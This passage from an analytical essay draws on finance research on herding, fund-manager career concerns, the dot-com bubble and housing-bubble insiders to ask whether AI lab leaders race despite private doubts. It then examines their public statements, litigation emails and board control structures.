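The herding measure, H, could also detect managers crowding into an industry. One manager excited about computers might buy IBM while another buys Apple, which would not look like herding in either stock. When the researchers treated each industry as a single stock, H fell to 1.3 percent. This weakens the case that managers copy each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, point out that managers rarely learn of one another's individual trades in time to imitate them, so deliberate copying should be easier to find at the level of industries or countries.

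Mutual funds herd slightly more. Wermers, in *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices* (1999), applied the same measure to nearly every American mutual fund that held shares between 1975 and 1994. Among stocks that at least five funds traded in a quarter, H averaged 3.4 percent. It was 4.0 percent for aggressive-growth funds and 1.6 percent for growth-and-income funds. Some of the herding came from funds that belonged to the same company and probably used the same research. When Wermers counted each company as one investor, the average fell to about 2 percent. He had only quarterly holdings data for most funds, so he could not see which had traded first.

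### Why trading alike doesn't prove copying

Managers can make the same trades without copying each other. When interest rates jump, for example, shares become less attractive and many investors sell at once. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding", and call herding intentional only when people change their decisions because of what others did. Managers who copy intentionally may have motives other than reputation, such as thinking that others know something or being paid to match them.

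In the earlier example, Beth copied Ana's investment despite her own bad signal. A researcher with their trading records would see two purchases, just as if both women had received good news. Bikhchandani and Sharma conclude that investors' motives will be hard to separate without data on what they privately expected.

Later prices offer a partial test of why managers herd. If managers buy a stock because they have learned something true about the company, its price should rise and stay up. If they buy to protect their reputations, they will tend to pay too much, and the price should eventually fall back. Wermers found that the stocks herds of funds bought did about 4 percent better over the next six months than the stocks they sold, with no sign of a reversal. He concluded that information explained the herding better than reputation did. The difference came mainly from small companies,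 and in the second half of the period he studied, it was significant only for them.

Six months may be too short to see the damage from herding. *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2011) models managers who care about both their trading profits and what clients think of their ability. Suppose several managers have bought a stock, and the evidence now suggests it is worth $100. A manager with private good news about the company will look skilled if she buys too. If looking skilled is worth $3 to her, she will pay up to $103, and a dealer who knows this can charge her nearly that much. A manager with bad news doesn't sell, because selling would suggest that she had misread the company. The price therefore tends to keep rising until the company's real value becomes known, and then it falls.

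If this is right, reputational herding would at first produce the rising prices that Wermers found. Dasgupta and colleagues cite several studies, including one of their own, which found that returns reverse over longer periods. But prices would also reverse if the managers had sincerely been too optimistic. In the model, investors with private doubts do nothing. An investor who had stopped believing in a company might likewise keep her shares and say nothing, and no measure of buying and selling would identify her.

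Jiang and Verardo found that funds that tended to trade against the crowd later outperformed those that followed it by about 2 percentage points a year. According to a summary by CFA Institute (2019), the gap lasted up to two years, and the contrarian funds' trades anticipated the crowd's. This fits the prediction that able managers trust their own information and less able ones copy others. It doesn't show that the copiers were protecting their reputations, since a manager who knows that others are better informed has good reason to follow them.

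In an older study of 274 funds from the end of 1974 to the end of 1984, Grinblatt, Titman and Wermers found instead that funds that herded more did better. The advantage disappeared once they accounted for those funds' tendency to buy shares that had recently risen.

### Who loses their job

Chevalier and Ellison looked for direct evidence of this pressure by following 453 managers who each ran a growth fund or a growth and income fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as dismissed if she lost her fund and then either disappeared from the directory or ended up managing less money. By this definition, 15.5 percent of managers were dismissed each year.

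Younger managers were more likely to lose their jobs after bad results. A manager of average age, about 44, whose results trailed the average by 10 percentage points was 7 points more likely to lose her job. For a manager ten years younger, the figure was 14 points. Holmström's theory predicts this, but it would also happen if older managers had become hard to remove.

For managers under 45, trailing the market raised the chance of dismissal much more than beating it lowered that chance. Each point behind the market added about 1.7 percentage points, while each point ahead removed only about 0.3. A bet with equal odds of finishing 5 points ahead or 5 points behind would therefore raise a young manager's chance of dismissal by 8.6 points if it failed and lower it by 1.6 if it succeeded. On average, her clients would match the market, but her chance of losing her job would rise by 3.5 points.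 Older managers did not face this asymmetry.

Employers also seemed to punish unusual choices directly. A 35-year-old manager with poor results was 4.5 percentage points more likely to lose her job if her fund's mix of industries was distinctly unusual than if, with the same results, it was close to her peers' mix. For managers of that age who beat the market, the estimated difference was 2 points, which could be due to chance. Both differences were smaller for managers aged 45.

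Young managers behaved as if they knew this. A manager ten years younger than average chose a mix of industries about 11 percent closer to the typical fund's, while one ten years older than average took about 7 percent more of the risk that comes from departing from the market. Chevalier and Ellison thought these results supported the models in which career concerns cause herding, and counted against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that young managers will be bold.

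Other explanations also fit these findings. Young managers may hold conventional portfolios because fund companies give them less freedom, not because they fear for their jobs. Penalizing unusual choices may also protect clients, who can reasonably object if they buy a growth fund and its manager follows a different strategy. Some of the managers counted as dismissed probably left by choice. The researchers also had no data on bonuses, which might have encouraged unusual choices.

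Jeff Vinik's time running Fidelity's huge Magellan fund shows how an unusual choice can attract blame. In 1995 the press criticised him for owning too many technology shares, although Magellan beat 80 percent of growth funds that year. He then cut technology shares from nearly 40 percent of the fund to less than 4 percent, and raised bonds and short-term investments from 6 percent to about 30 percent. Magellan trailed the market by six points in 1996, and he left. The New York Times wrote that what got him into trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it". He still had a good enough reputation to open a hedge fund that November.

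A fund company may also replace a manager mainly to calm its clients. Chevalier and Ellison estimated that bad results drove away about 45 percent less money if the fund had since changed its manager, though the estimate is imprecise. The company could therefore gain from firing a manager even if it doubted that her successor would do any better. Similarly, if investors panicked over an AI lab's slowdown, its board might replace the lab's leader to calm them, whether or not the directors thought that slowing down was wrong.

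### What happens to forecasters who stand apart

Stock analysts provide a cleaner test than fund managers in one respect, because their forecasts of companies' profits can be checked against the actual results. Researchers can therefore separate the penalty for being unusual from the penalty for being wrong. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, even when these were as accurate as other analysts' forecasts.

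Chevalier and Ellison describe an earlier version of the research, which found that younger analysts kept closer to the consensus and tended to publish after older ones. They also cite Lamont's study of economic forecasters from 1971 to 1989, which found that forecasters moved further from the consensus as they aged. The pattern therefore holds in three occupations. None of the studies could measure a forecaster's private estimate, so an inexperienced analyst who publishes the consensus figure may be hiding a different estimate, or may sensibly trust more experienced colleagues.

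Investors appear to allow for herding by analysts. In *Do Analysts Herd?*, Jegadeesh and Kim (2007) found that share prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved towards it, as one would expect if investors know that agreeing is easier and less risky than disagreeing. By the same reasoning, a lab leader's warning should carry more weight if her rivals are silent than if they have all just said the same thing.

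Lütje asked asset managers directly about herding in a questionnaire. *To Be Good or To Be Better* distinguishes managers who herd and try to be good from those who don't herd and try to be better than their competitors. The herding managers described themselves as generally more risk-averse. But when the survey put them in a short contest against other managers, they were willing to take more risk than the non-herding managers, which Lütje attributes to their fear of falling out of the herd.

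This finding is the closest match in the fund research to a cautious person joining a race. It suggests that the same fear can make people timid in ordinary times and lead them to take risks when everyone else is pulling ahead. However, it is based on what people said they would do in an imagined contest, with no clients' money or jobs at stake.

### Whether losing funds gamble

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that savers tend to send new money to the funds that did best over the calendar year. A finish near the top brings in far more money than a middling one, so a manager who is behind in June has a reason to take more risk. Brown, Harlow and Starks tested this in *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), using 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns in the later months more than funds that were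 ahead.

*Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Schwarz 2012) explains why other researchers got mixed results. Ranking funds by their mid-year returns also tends to sort them by how much risk they happened to take. For example, funds that all normally have a volatility of 15 percent might have 18 or 12 percent in the first half of one year. If the market rises, the riskier funds will mostly be ahead at mid-year. When all the funds return to 15 percent in the second half, the losers seem to have raised their risk by a quarter and the winners to have cut theirs by a sixth, though no manager decided to change anything. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind increased their risk.

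Fear of dismissal can lead fund managers who have fallen behind to take less risk instead of more. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele reported in 2009 that mutual fund managers who were behind at mid-year took more risk than the leaders when their jobs were fairly safe, typically after markets had risen. After markets had fallen, when more managers were losing their jobs, those who were behind cut their risk relative to the leaders. The desire to catch up evidently competes with the fear of dismissal, and the state of the market helps determine which is stronger.

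If labs behaved like funds, a lab that had fallen behind would take more risks during an investment boom and fewer in a slump. But the analogy is loose, because a fund manager can avoid attention by buying what everyone else owns, while a lab that wants to look normal to its investors during a boom has to keep spending.

*The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, a 2024 paper from the US Office of Financial Research, complicates the tournament theory. It compares the volatility of returns in the two halves of the year at hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy or professional investors). Second-half volatility was 0.2 percent higher for funds at the bottom of the mid-year ranking than for those at the top. But the best performers also increased their risk, so the funds in the middle were the steadiest.

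In a simple contest for first place, the best funds would have protected their lead. Perhaps their managers were competing with each other for the very top, or felt they could afford to lose some of their gains. A leader taking more risk is not enough to refute the view that rank matters. Similarly, a leading lab that speeds up could be responding to its rank, its recent success or neither.

### The technology bubble

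The closest financial parallel to the AI boom is the technology bubble of the late 1990s. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index peaked in March 2000 and then lost more than three quarters of its value. Many professional investors had said prices were too high, but some of them bought anyway.

In a 2004 study, Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel examined hedge funds' holdings from 1998 to 2000. The funds owned a lot of technology shares and did little to hold prices down. But they sold many of the shares before those shares fell, and so avoided much of the crash. They seem to have known they were in a bubble, and to have stayed in because they expected it to grow.

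These managers may have thought that the shares were worth half their price but that the price would rise for another year, in which case buying was a reasonable bet. It would therefore be wrong to say that they acted against their own judgment. Hedge fund managers often have their own money in their funds, so many of them would probably have made the same bet without any clients. Their behavior seems closer to the competition explanation, in which each person's best choice depends on what she expects others to do.

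Refusing to buy technology shares during the bubble could ruin a fund manager. Julian Robertson, whose Tiger Management was one of the largest hedge fund firms in the world, would not pay what he considered irrational prices for them. His funds lost money while others soared, and clients withdrew billions of dollars. In March 2000, just as the bubble began to burst, he announced that he was closing the funds. He had also lost heavily on other bets, including one on the yen in 1998. Still, his clients could have done well by keeping their money with him for another year.

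Robertson was in his sixties and had one of the best records in the business. Chevalier and Ellison's results suggest that such a manager could safely invest differently from his peers. His long record may have made his clients more patient, but a record can't stop clients from leaving when they see their neighbours getting rich. An AI founder who depends on investors' money could face the same danger.

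Robin Greenwood and Stefan Nagel found in a 2009 study that, around the peak of the technology bubble, mutual funds with younger managers held more technology shares, relative to other funds of the same style, than funds with older managers did. The younger managers bought these shares as prices rose and sold them as prices fell. If they had mainly feared standing out, they should have stayed close to the typical fund, as young managers had a few years earlier.

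Greenwood and Nagel thought inexperience was the more likely cause. A manager who has never lived through a crash may sincerely expect a boom to continue, in which case she is following her own judgment, even if that judgment is poor. Savers increased the effect by putting large sums into the younger managers' funds before the peak. However, age is only a rough measure of experience, and younger managers may also have understood the new companies better or felt they had less to lose.

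The way fund managers are paid could make them less likely to follow the crowd. In a 2008 study, Nishant Dass, Massimo Massa and Rajdeep Patgiri compared mutual fund advisers' contracts and found that funds with stronger financial incentives held fewer of the bubble's most inflated shares. The researchers argue that managers who keep enough of the gain from being right will accept the risk of being wrong alone. But the contracts may not have caused the difference, because companies that chose to offer strong incentives may also have hired more independent managers.

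Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), studied how analysts' forecasts affected their later careers. More accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus also did better. During the stock market mania, careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

Optimism also helped an analyst's career more when she covered companies whose shares her own firm was helping to sell, which gave her employer a commercial reason to prefer good news. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, employers punish dissent because they mistake it for incompetence, whereas these employers could have known that a pessimistic analyst was right and still promoted someone else. Better information about who is competent would therefore reduce the pressure to conform in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but not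 this commercial pressure to be optimistic.

### What carries over to AI labs

The fund studies support the reputation explanation most strongly for people who have short records and are easy to replace. The explanation therefore fits a newly hired lab executive or a junior partner at a venture capital fund better than a founder with a decade of successes. The effects on behaviour were also modest. If career concerns brought a lab's release date forward by 11 percent, the gap between young managers' portfolios and average ones, a model due in ten months would come out about a month earlier. Nobody has measured whether the pressure inside a lab is stronger than the pressure on fund managers, and the bubble suggests that client pressure can grow quickly in a boom.

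One fund is usually too small to affect the risk its manager worries about. Robertson could not have prevented or burst the bubble by selling, even if a few friends had sold too. A frontier lab that slows down, however, may reduce the danger and may change what its rivals do. Funds therefore make it easier to study how career concerns affect decisions, because a manager can act differently from competitors without worrying much about how they will respond. But for the same reason, fund studies can't show how much of a lab's speed comes from its leader's career concerns and how much from competition that would affect any owner.

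Lab leaders also face fewer obstacles to copying each other than fund managers do, because they can compare models almost at once, while fund managers learn of their rivals' holdings weeks or months late. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), a theoretical paper, points out that making funds disclose their holdings more often protects investors but also makes copying easier.

In most of these studies, "risk" means how much a fund's returns vary or how much its portfolio differs from those of other funds. A manager who holds the same shares as everyone else counts as cautious, even if those shares are about to lose half their value. Evidence that fearful managers avoid risk therefore doesn't imply that fearful lab leaders will avoid dangerous technology. They might instead avoid unusual choices, and among frontier labs in 2026, slowing down would be unusual.

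A lab leader also cannot do what the successful hedge funds did. They held stocks as the bubble grew and sold before it burst, leaving the losses to others. An investor in a lab could try the same with her shares, but selling them would not protect her or anyone else from a catastrophe that the lab's AI caused.

Caution is also harder to prove right in AI. Within about a year of closing his funds, Robertson could show he had been right by pointing to the price of almost any technology share. If a lab leader slowed down and no catastrophe followed, her investors could not tell whether she had helped to prevent one or had given up the lead for nothing.

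## Do the decision makers really hold private doubts?

Records of what fund managers bought don't show what they privately thought, and the evidence about AI leaders has a similar gap. If AI leaders think they are moving at about the right speed, they aren't acting against their own judgment, so there is no conflict that career fears or a desire to come first could explain.

A leader who fears AI may still be following her own judgment when she builds it, because she may expect someone worse to build it if she doesn't. The competition explanation applies only if she thinks the labs together are going too fast, and the reputation explanation applies only if she thinks her own lab should slow down even if the others don't.

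What people say is better evidence of their beliefs if saying it hurts their interests, or if they don't expect the public to hear it. Someone who tells a reporter that a bridge is unsafe may just enjoy the attention, but they probably believe it if they also quietly drive twenty miles around the bridge every morning.

### Public warnings

In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, TIME reported. The statement did not commit them to any action. In March 2023, Musk signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and registered his own AI company, xAI.

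Some leaders have put numbers on the danger. In September 2025 Amodei said there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and earlier that year Musk put the chance of "annihilation" at 20 percent. Hassabis has said only that the risk isn't zero. The two estimates are hard to compare because Amodei's may include outcomes that most people would survive.

A high risk estimate also doesn't show that a leader thinks her lab should slow down alone. No lab head seems to have published an estimate of how much slowing down alone would reduce the risk.

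### What the employees signed

The employee statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually had 1,386 signatories. They wrote that once AI automates AI research, progress may outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so people inside the labs give the competition explanation themselves. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

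Most signatories probably risked little by signing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their own chief executive. But 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous on 28 July, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list. The anonymous signatories may have feared for their careers or disliked publicity.

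The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately slowing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred planning to panicking. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Only a few of the signatories run companies, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now heads Safe Superintelligence. Several others are senior enough to influence decisions, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. When akrolsmir copied the list, the 867 people who had signed by name did not include Altman, Hassabis, Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg or OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

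Their absence doesn't show that they lack doubts. Altman told reporters the same week that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". Two weeks earlier, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, to test models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes that plan and a letter in favour of open models. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia persuaded OpenAI, Google and others to support the letter. Open models would make a slowdown harder to enforce, because anyone can download and modify them. A company might support them for commercial reasons whatever its chief executive privately feared.

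People have less reason to perform for an audience in anonymous interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But only seven of the interviewees worked at frontier labs at the time, and four more had left one. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and those already worried may have been more willing to talk. The interviews suggest that researchers' fear is sincere, but they aren't evidence of what chief executives believe.

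### Three people who went further

Jacob Coxon signed the employee statement in July and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later because he didn't want to contribute to what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked. Curi and colleagues report that he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, compares his decision to the economist Albert Hirschman's choice between leaving an organisation ("exit") and staying to change it ("voice").

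It is unclear how much Coxon lost by leaving. A skilled AI researcher can easily find other work, and people who leave a company normally keep the shares they have earned. Still, his resignation is better evidence of sincere doubt than a signature on a statement his employer liked.

Evan Hubinger supported Coxon but stayed at Anthropic. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. He may not have risked much by writing this, since Amodei published his own call to slow down within a week. He is also not necessarily acting against his judgment if he considers Anthropic the lab most likely to reduce the danger.

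Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is closer to the decisions than either of them. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, he wrote that no lab, including his own, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

But "for much longer" implies that full speed was still acceptable for a while. OpenAI published the essay on its own website, so Pachocki was not defying his employer. He also called racing ahead at all costs "absurd" for anyone who takes the stakes seriously. He may have wanted everyone to slow down, and the remark doesn't show that he thought OpenAI should slow down alone.

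### Emails, a diary and testimony

Lawsuits sometimes reveal what leaders wrote before they had a public position to defend. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, accusing them of breaking a promise to keep the company a nonprofit, and the case made many of the founders' private messages public.

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, months before they founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit and pay its staff as a start-up would. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email.

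Altman would hardly have wondered about stopping AI if he saw no danger in it, and he had no AI product to advertise. But he was emailing Musk, who was already warning about AI and could fund the project, so he had a reason to sound worried. Still, he had written on his blog that February that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so his private and public views seem to have matched.

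The email is stronger evidence for the view that leaders follow their own judgment than for the reputation explanation. When Altman concluded that he should help build AI, he did not yet have an AI lab to lose or investors in it who could dismiss him. The conclusion was also convenient for someone who wanted to build AI.

Other emails show the founders worrying about who would control AI. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI existed partly to avoid a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence, and that the terms Musk wanted could give him that kind of power. Someone who mainly fears that the wrong person will win has a reason to hurry. So evidence that a founder is afraid of AI may help explain why he races, but it doesn't show that he privately wants to slow down.

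Brockman apparently wrote his diary for himself, which makes it more private than email. In September 2017 he wrote that this was the only chance to "get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge quoted these notes in the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial, according to Fortune (2026). The notes are good evidence that at least one founder thought about his own wealth while OpenAI was a nonprofit, but they don't show whether he feared a catastrophe or whether the prospect of money changed his view of that risk.

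The trial was a poor place to look for such fears. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The lawyers therefore had little reason to present messages about the danger, so the lack of a confession in the evidence they chose is only weak evidence that no such fears existed. Stuart Russell did testify that the "winner take all" struggle over AI threatens humanity, SecurityWeek reported, but he was giving his own opinion of the industry, not evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believed.

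The testimony does give a reason to be careful with Altman's public statements. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman did not always tell the truth. Sutskever testified that he had considered his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before he and other directors removed Altman in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports both statements. These complaints were about how Altman ran the company, and they don't show whether he exaggerates his fears or hides them.

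The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had sued too late (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). It did not settle who was honest either.

### Whether mortgage managers protected themselves

People's personal financial decisions may reveal more about their beliefs than their emails do. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) uses this idea to test whether the people who turned mortgages into securities before the 2008 financial crisis had seen it coming. If they expected house prices to crash but packaged the loans anyway because it paid well, they should have sold their own houses or avoided buying more.

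The researchers chose 400 mid-level managers, such as traders and vice presidents, from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in early 2006. They compared the managers with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, while the lawyers matched the managers in age and location. The researchers used public records to trace the homes each person bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

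The table adds together the yearly rates for 2004, 2005 and 2006, when prices were rising fast.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Mortgage managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one | 29 | 22 | 20 |
| Sold a home without replacing it | 9 | 13 | 11 |

The managers bought more homes than the other groups and sold fewer. After allowing for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the clearest difference was that managers bought more than analysts in 2005. Many of the other differences could be due to chance. But managers who expected a crash should have bought less than the other groups, and there was no sign that they did.

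The managers did not seem more cautious where the bubble was largest. House prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170 percent and then fell by over 40 percent, a much larger swing than New York's. In 2004 and 2005 the managers bought homes more often than the analysts did, and the gap was about four times as large in Southern California as in the New York area, though the Californian comparison included only 52 people.

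Buying and selling homes also left the managers worse off. By the end of 2010, these trades had reduced their returns by 3.8 percentage points compared with keeping the homes they started with, while the analysts and lawyers each lost about 2 points. Managers at firms that sold mortgage securities lost 7.2 points, and those at firms that bought them lost 1.6. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers had known they were passing bad investments to others.

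Large bonuses don't seem to have tempted managers to buy houses despite having doubts. If they had expected the bonuses to end, they should have bought cheaper houses relative to their incomes, but the average price they paid rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, much as it did for the analysts. Many then sold soon after the crash, some after losing their jobs, which suggests that they had expected the boom to last.

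The managers therefore seem to have misjudged house prices rather than hidden what they knew. In a preliminary draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) also found that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did. Knowing about mortgage securities evidently didn't help the managers judge the housing market.

The data did not cover all of the managers' finances, so some managers may have bet against housing in other ways. People also buy houses to live in and to impress their neighbours. A few managers may have known better even if the average manager did not. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people who created mortgage securities called them garbage. But a trader could think a particular bundle of loans was terrible and still believe that house prices across the country would not fall.

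The study also can't show why the managers were wrong. They earned their living from the housing boom, so their pay may have shaped their beliefs. In that case their incentives still did harm, but by distorting their judgment rather than by making them act against it.

The question about the mortgage managers was whether they kept quiet about a danger they saw. AI leaders warn about the danger in public, so here the question is whether they privately believe their own warnings.

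### The banker who kept dancing

One banker, Charles Prince, did voice some doubt. In July 2007, a few months before he lost his job as chief executive of Citigroup, he told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". People often quote this as an admission that bankers knowingly took excessive risks because their rivals did.

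But Prince was talking about loans for corporate takeovers, while the losses that forced him out came mainly from mortgage securities. He later told the official inquiry into the crisis that he learned of the bank's largest mortgage holdings only after the market had begun to collapse. He knowingly took risks in takeover lending, but he apparently didn't know how exposed his bank was to mortgages, which were more dangerous.

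Prince's account of the takeover loans sounds much like what the AI labs say. He told the inquiry that he couldn't have ordered his bankers to stay out of the market for a year, because he would have had no bankers left. Henry Paulson, then the US Treasury secretary, recalled in his memoir that Prince asked at a dinner in June 2007 whether regulators could order the banks not to take so many risks. Prince may have been sincere, since such an order would have restrained him too. But he gave the inquiry his explanation after the crash, when he had a strong motive to blame competition.

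### How to run the same test on AI leaders

Share sales can't show whether a lab head privately fears extinction. Suppose she owns $1 billion of her company's shares and expects them to triple if humanity survives. If she sold them and bought bonds, she would have perhaps $1.5 billion in that case. If everyone dies, both are worthless. She therefore does better to keep the shares whether she puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 50. A mortgage manager who expected a crash, by contrast, could protect himself by selling his house, because he would live through the crash and could use the money.

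Selling wouldn't prove much either, because people also sell shares to pay taxes or to avoid having all their wealth in one company. Cheng and colleagues preferred to study houses partly because loyalty can affect whether employees keep their company's stock. Some data on AI leaders' trades should still become available. Anthropic went public in November 2026, according to Zinner, and directors and top executives of listed American companies must report trades in their own company's shares, normally within two business days. OpenAI is still private, so Altman and Brockman don't have to report trades in its shares.

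Personal precautions are better evidence of worry about disasters that some people would survive than about disasters that nobody would. Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur he could fly to. He mentioned hostile AI among the dangers, along with a man-made virus and nuclear war. This suggests that his worry was real, but the supplies cost him little relative to his wealth, and he told a journalist about them. In 2023 he said that such preparations wouldn't help if artificial general intelligence went wrong.

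People might also save less because they expect to die soon or because they expect AI to make everyone rich. A lab employee who stopped paying into her pension could therefore be very frightened or very hopeful.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, the desire to be rich explains their conduct less well, though they still need the company to succeed if they want to give away billions. The pledge doesn't show whether they think Anthropic is going too fast.

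Political donations are more relevant evidence, because they can affect whether all the labs have to slow down. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposed strict state regulation of AI and campaigned against the New York legislator Alex Bores. His donation is hard to reconcile with a strong private wish for tighter rules, although he might have wanted a single federal law instead. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, but that money came from the company rather than from Amodei himself.

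There are too few lab heads for a statistical study like Cheng and colleagues', which needed 400 people in each group. Researchers could instead compare the homes, savings and donations of the labs' thousands of employees with those of equally well-paid engineers elsewhere. Nobody seems to have done this, and it would only reveal the beliefs of staff, who don't decide how fast the labs go.

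## Can lab leaders be dismissed or paid less for slowing down?

Stuart Russell claims that investors would fire any lab chief who "disarmed" alone. Of the six companies in the table, only Microsoft has a board that ordinary shareholders elect. Founders, a trust or a foundation control the boards of the other five, so outside investors could not vote out the chief executive even if they all wanted to.

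| Company and chief executive | Who chooses most of the directors who could dismiss him | What he gains if the company does well | Does that depend on rank or safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | An independent trust | Value of founder's shares | Not directly |
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | A nonprofit foundation | No shares, as of October 2025 | No |
| Alphabet, Sundar Pichai | Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Stock awards | Partly on rank among large companies |
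| Microsoft, Satya Nadella | Ordinary shareholders | Stock awards and a bonus | Partly on rank; a small part on security |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Value of founder's shares | Not directly |
| SpaceX, Elon Musk | Musk | Value of founder's shares, and stock awards | Not directly |

### Who could fire Dario Amodei

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei owned about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Ordinary shares alone would have given him little protection from investors. Anthropic therefore created two special shares that pay their holders nothing.

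One class of Anthropic stock belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which uses it to elect and remove four of the seven directors. Another belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this second class carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Issuing more stock does not reduce that percentage. The filing warns buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

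The four directors the trust appoints could dismiss Amodei even if all the founders objected. But the trustees have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

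Trustees like these are unlikely to want a chief executive fired for losing money. They might want it if they thought falling behind would harm Anthropic's mission, and the company's own argument for staying near the front would give them a reason to think so. They could also replace him for going too fast. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so in either case the trustees would have to act through the directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

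A vacancy can also leave the trust's appointees without a board majority. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) noted in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive would break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal.

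The founders' share protects them as a group, so Amodei still needs his colleagues' support. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the publicly traded shares. A disagreement among the founders over slowing down could therefore let public shareholders decide three of the board's seats, though not the trust's four.

Investors can't just wait for the founders to leave either. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining, but the board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms. The trust's share has no expiry date.

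### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's original design let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time as the technology became more powerful. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. Fortune (June 2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement.

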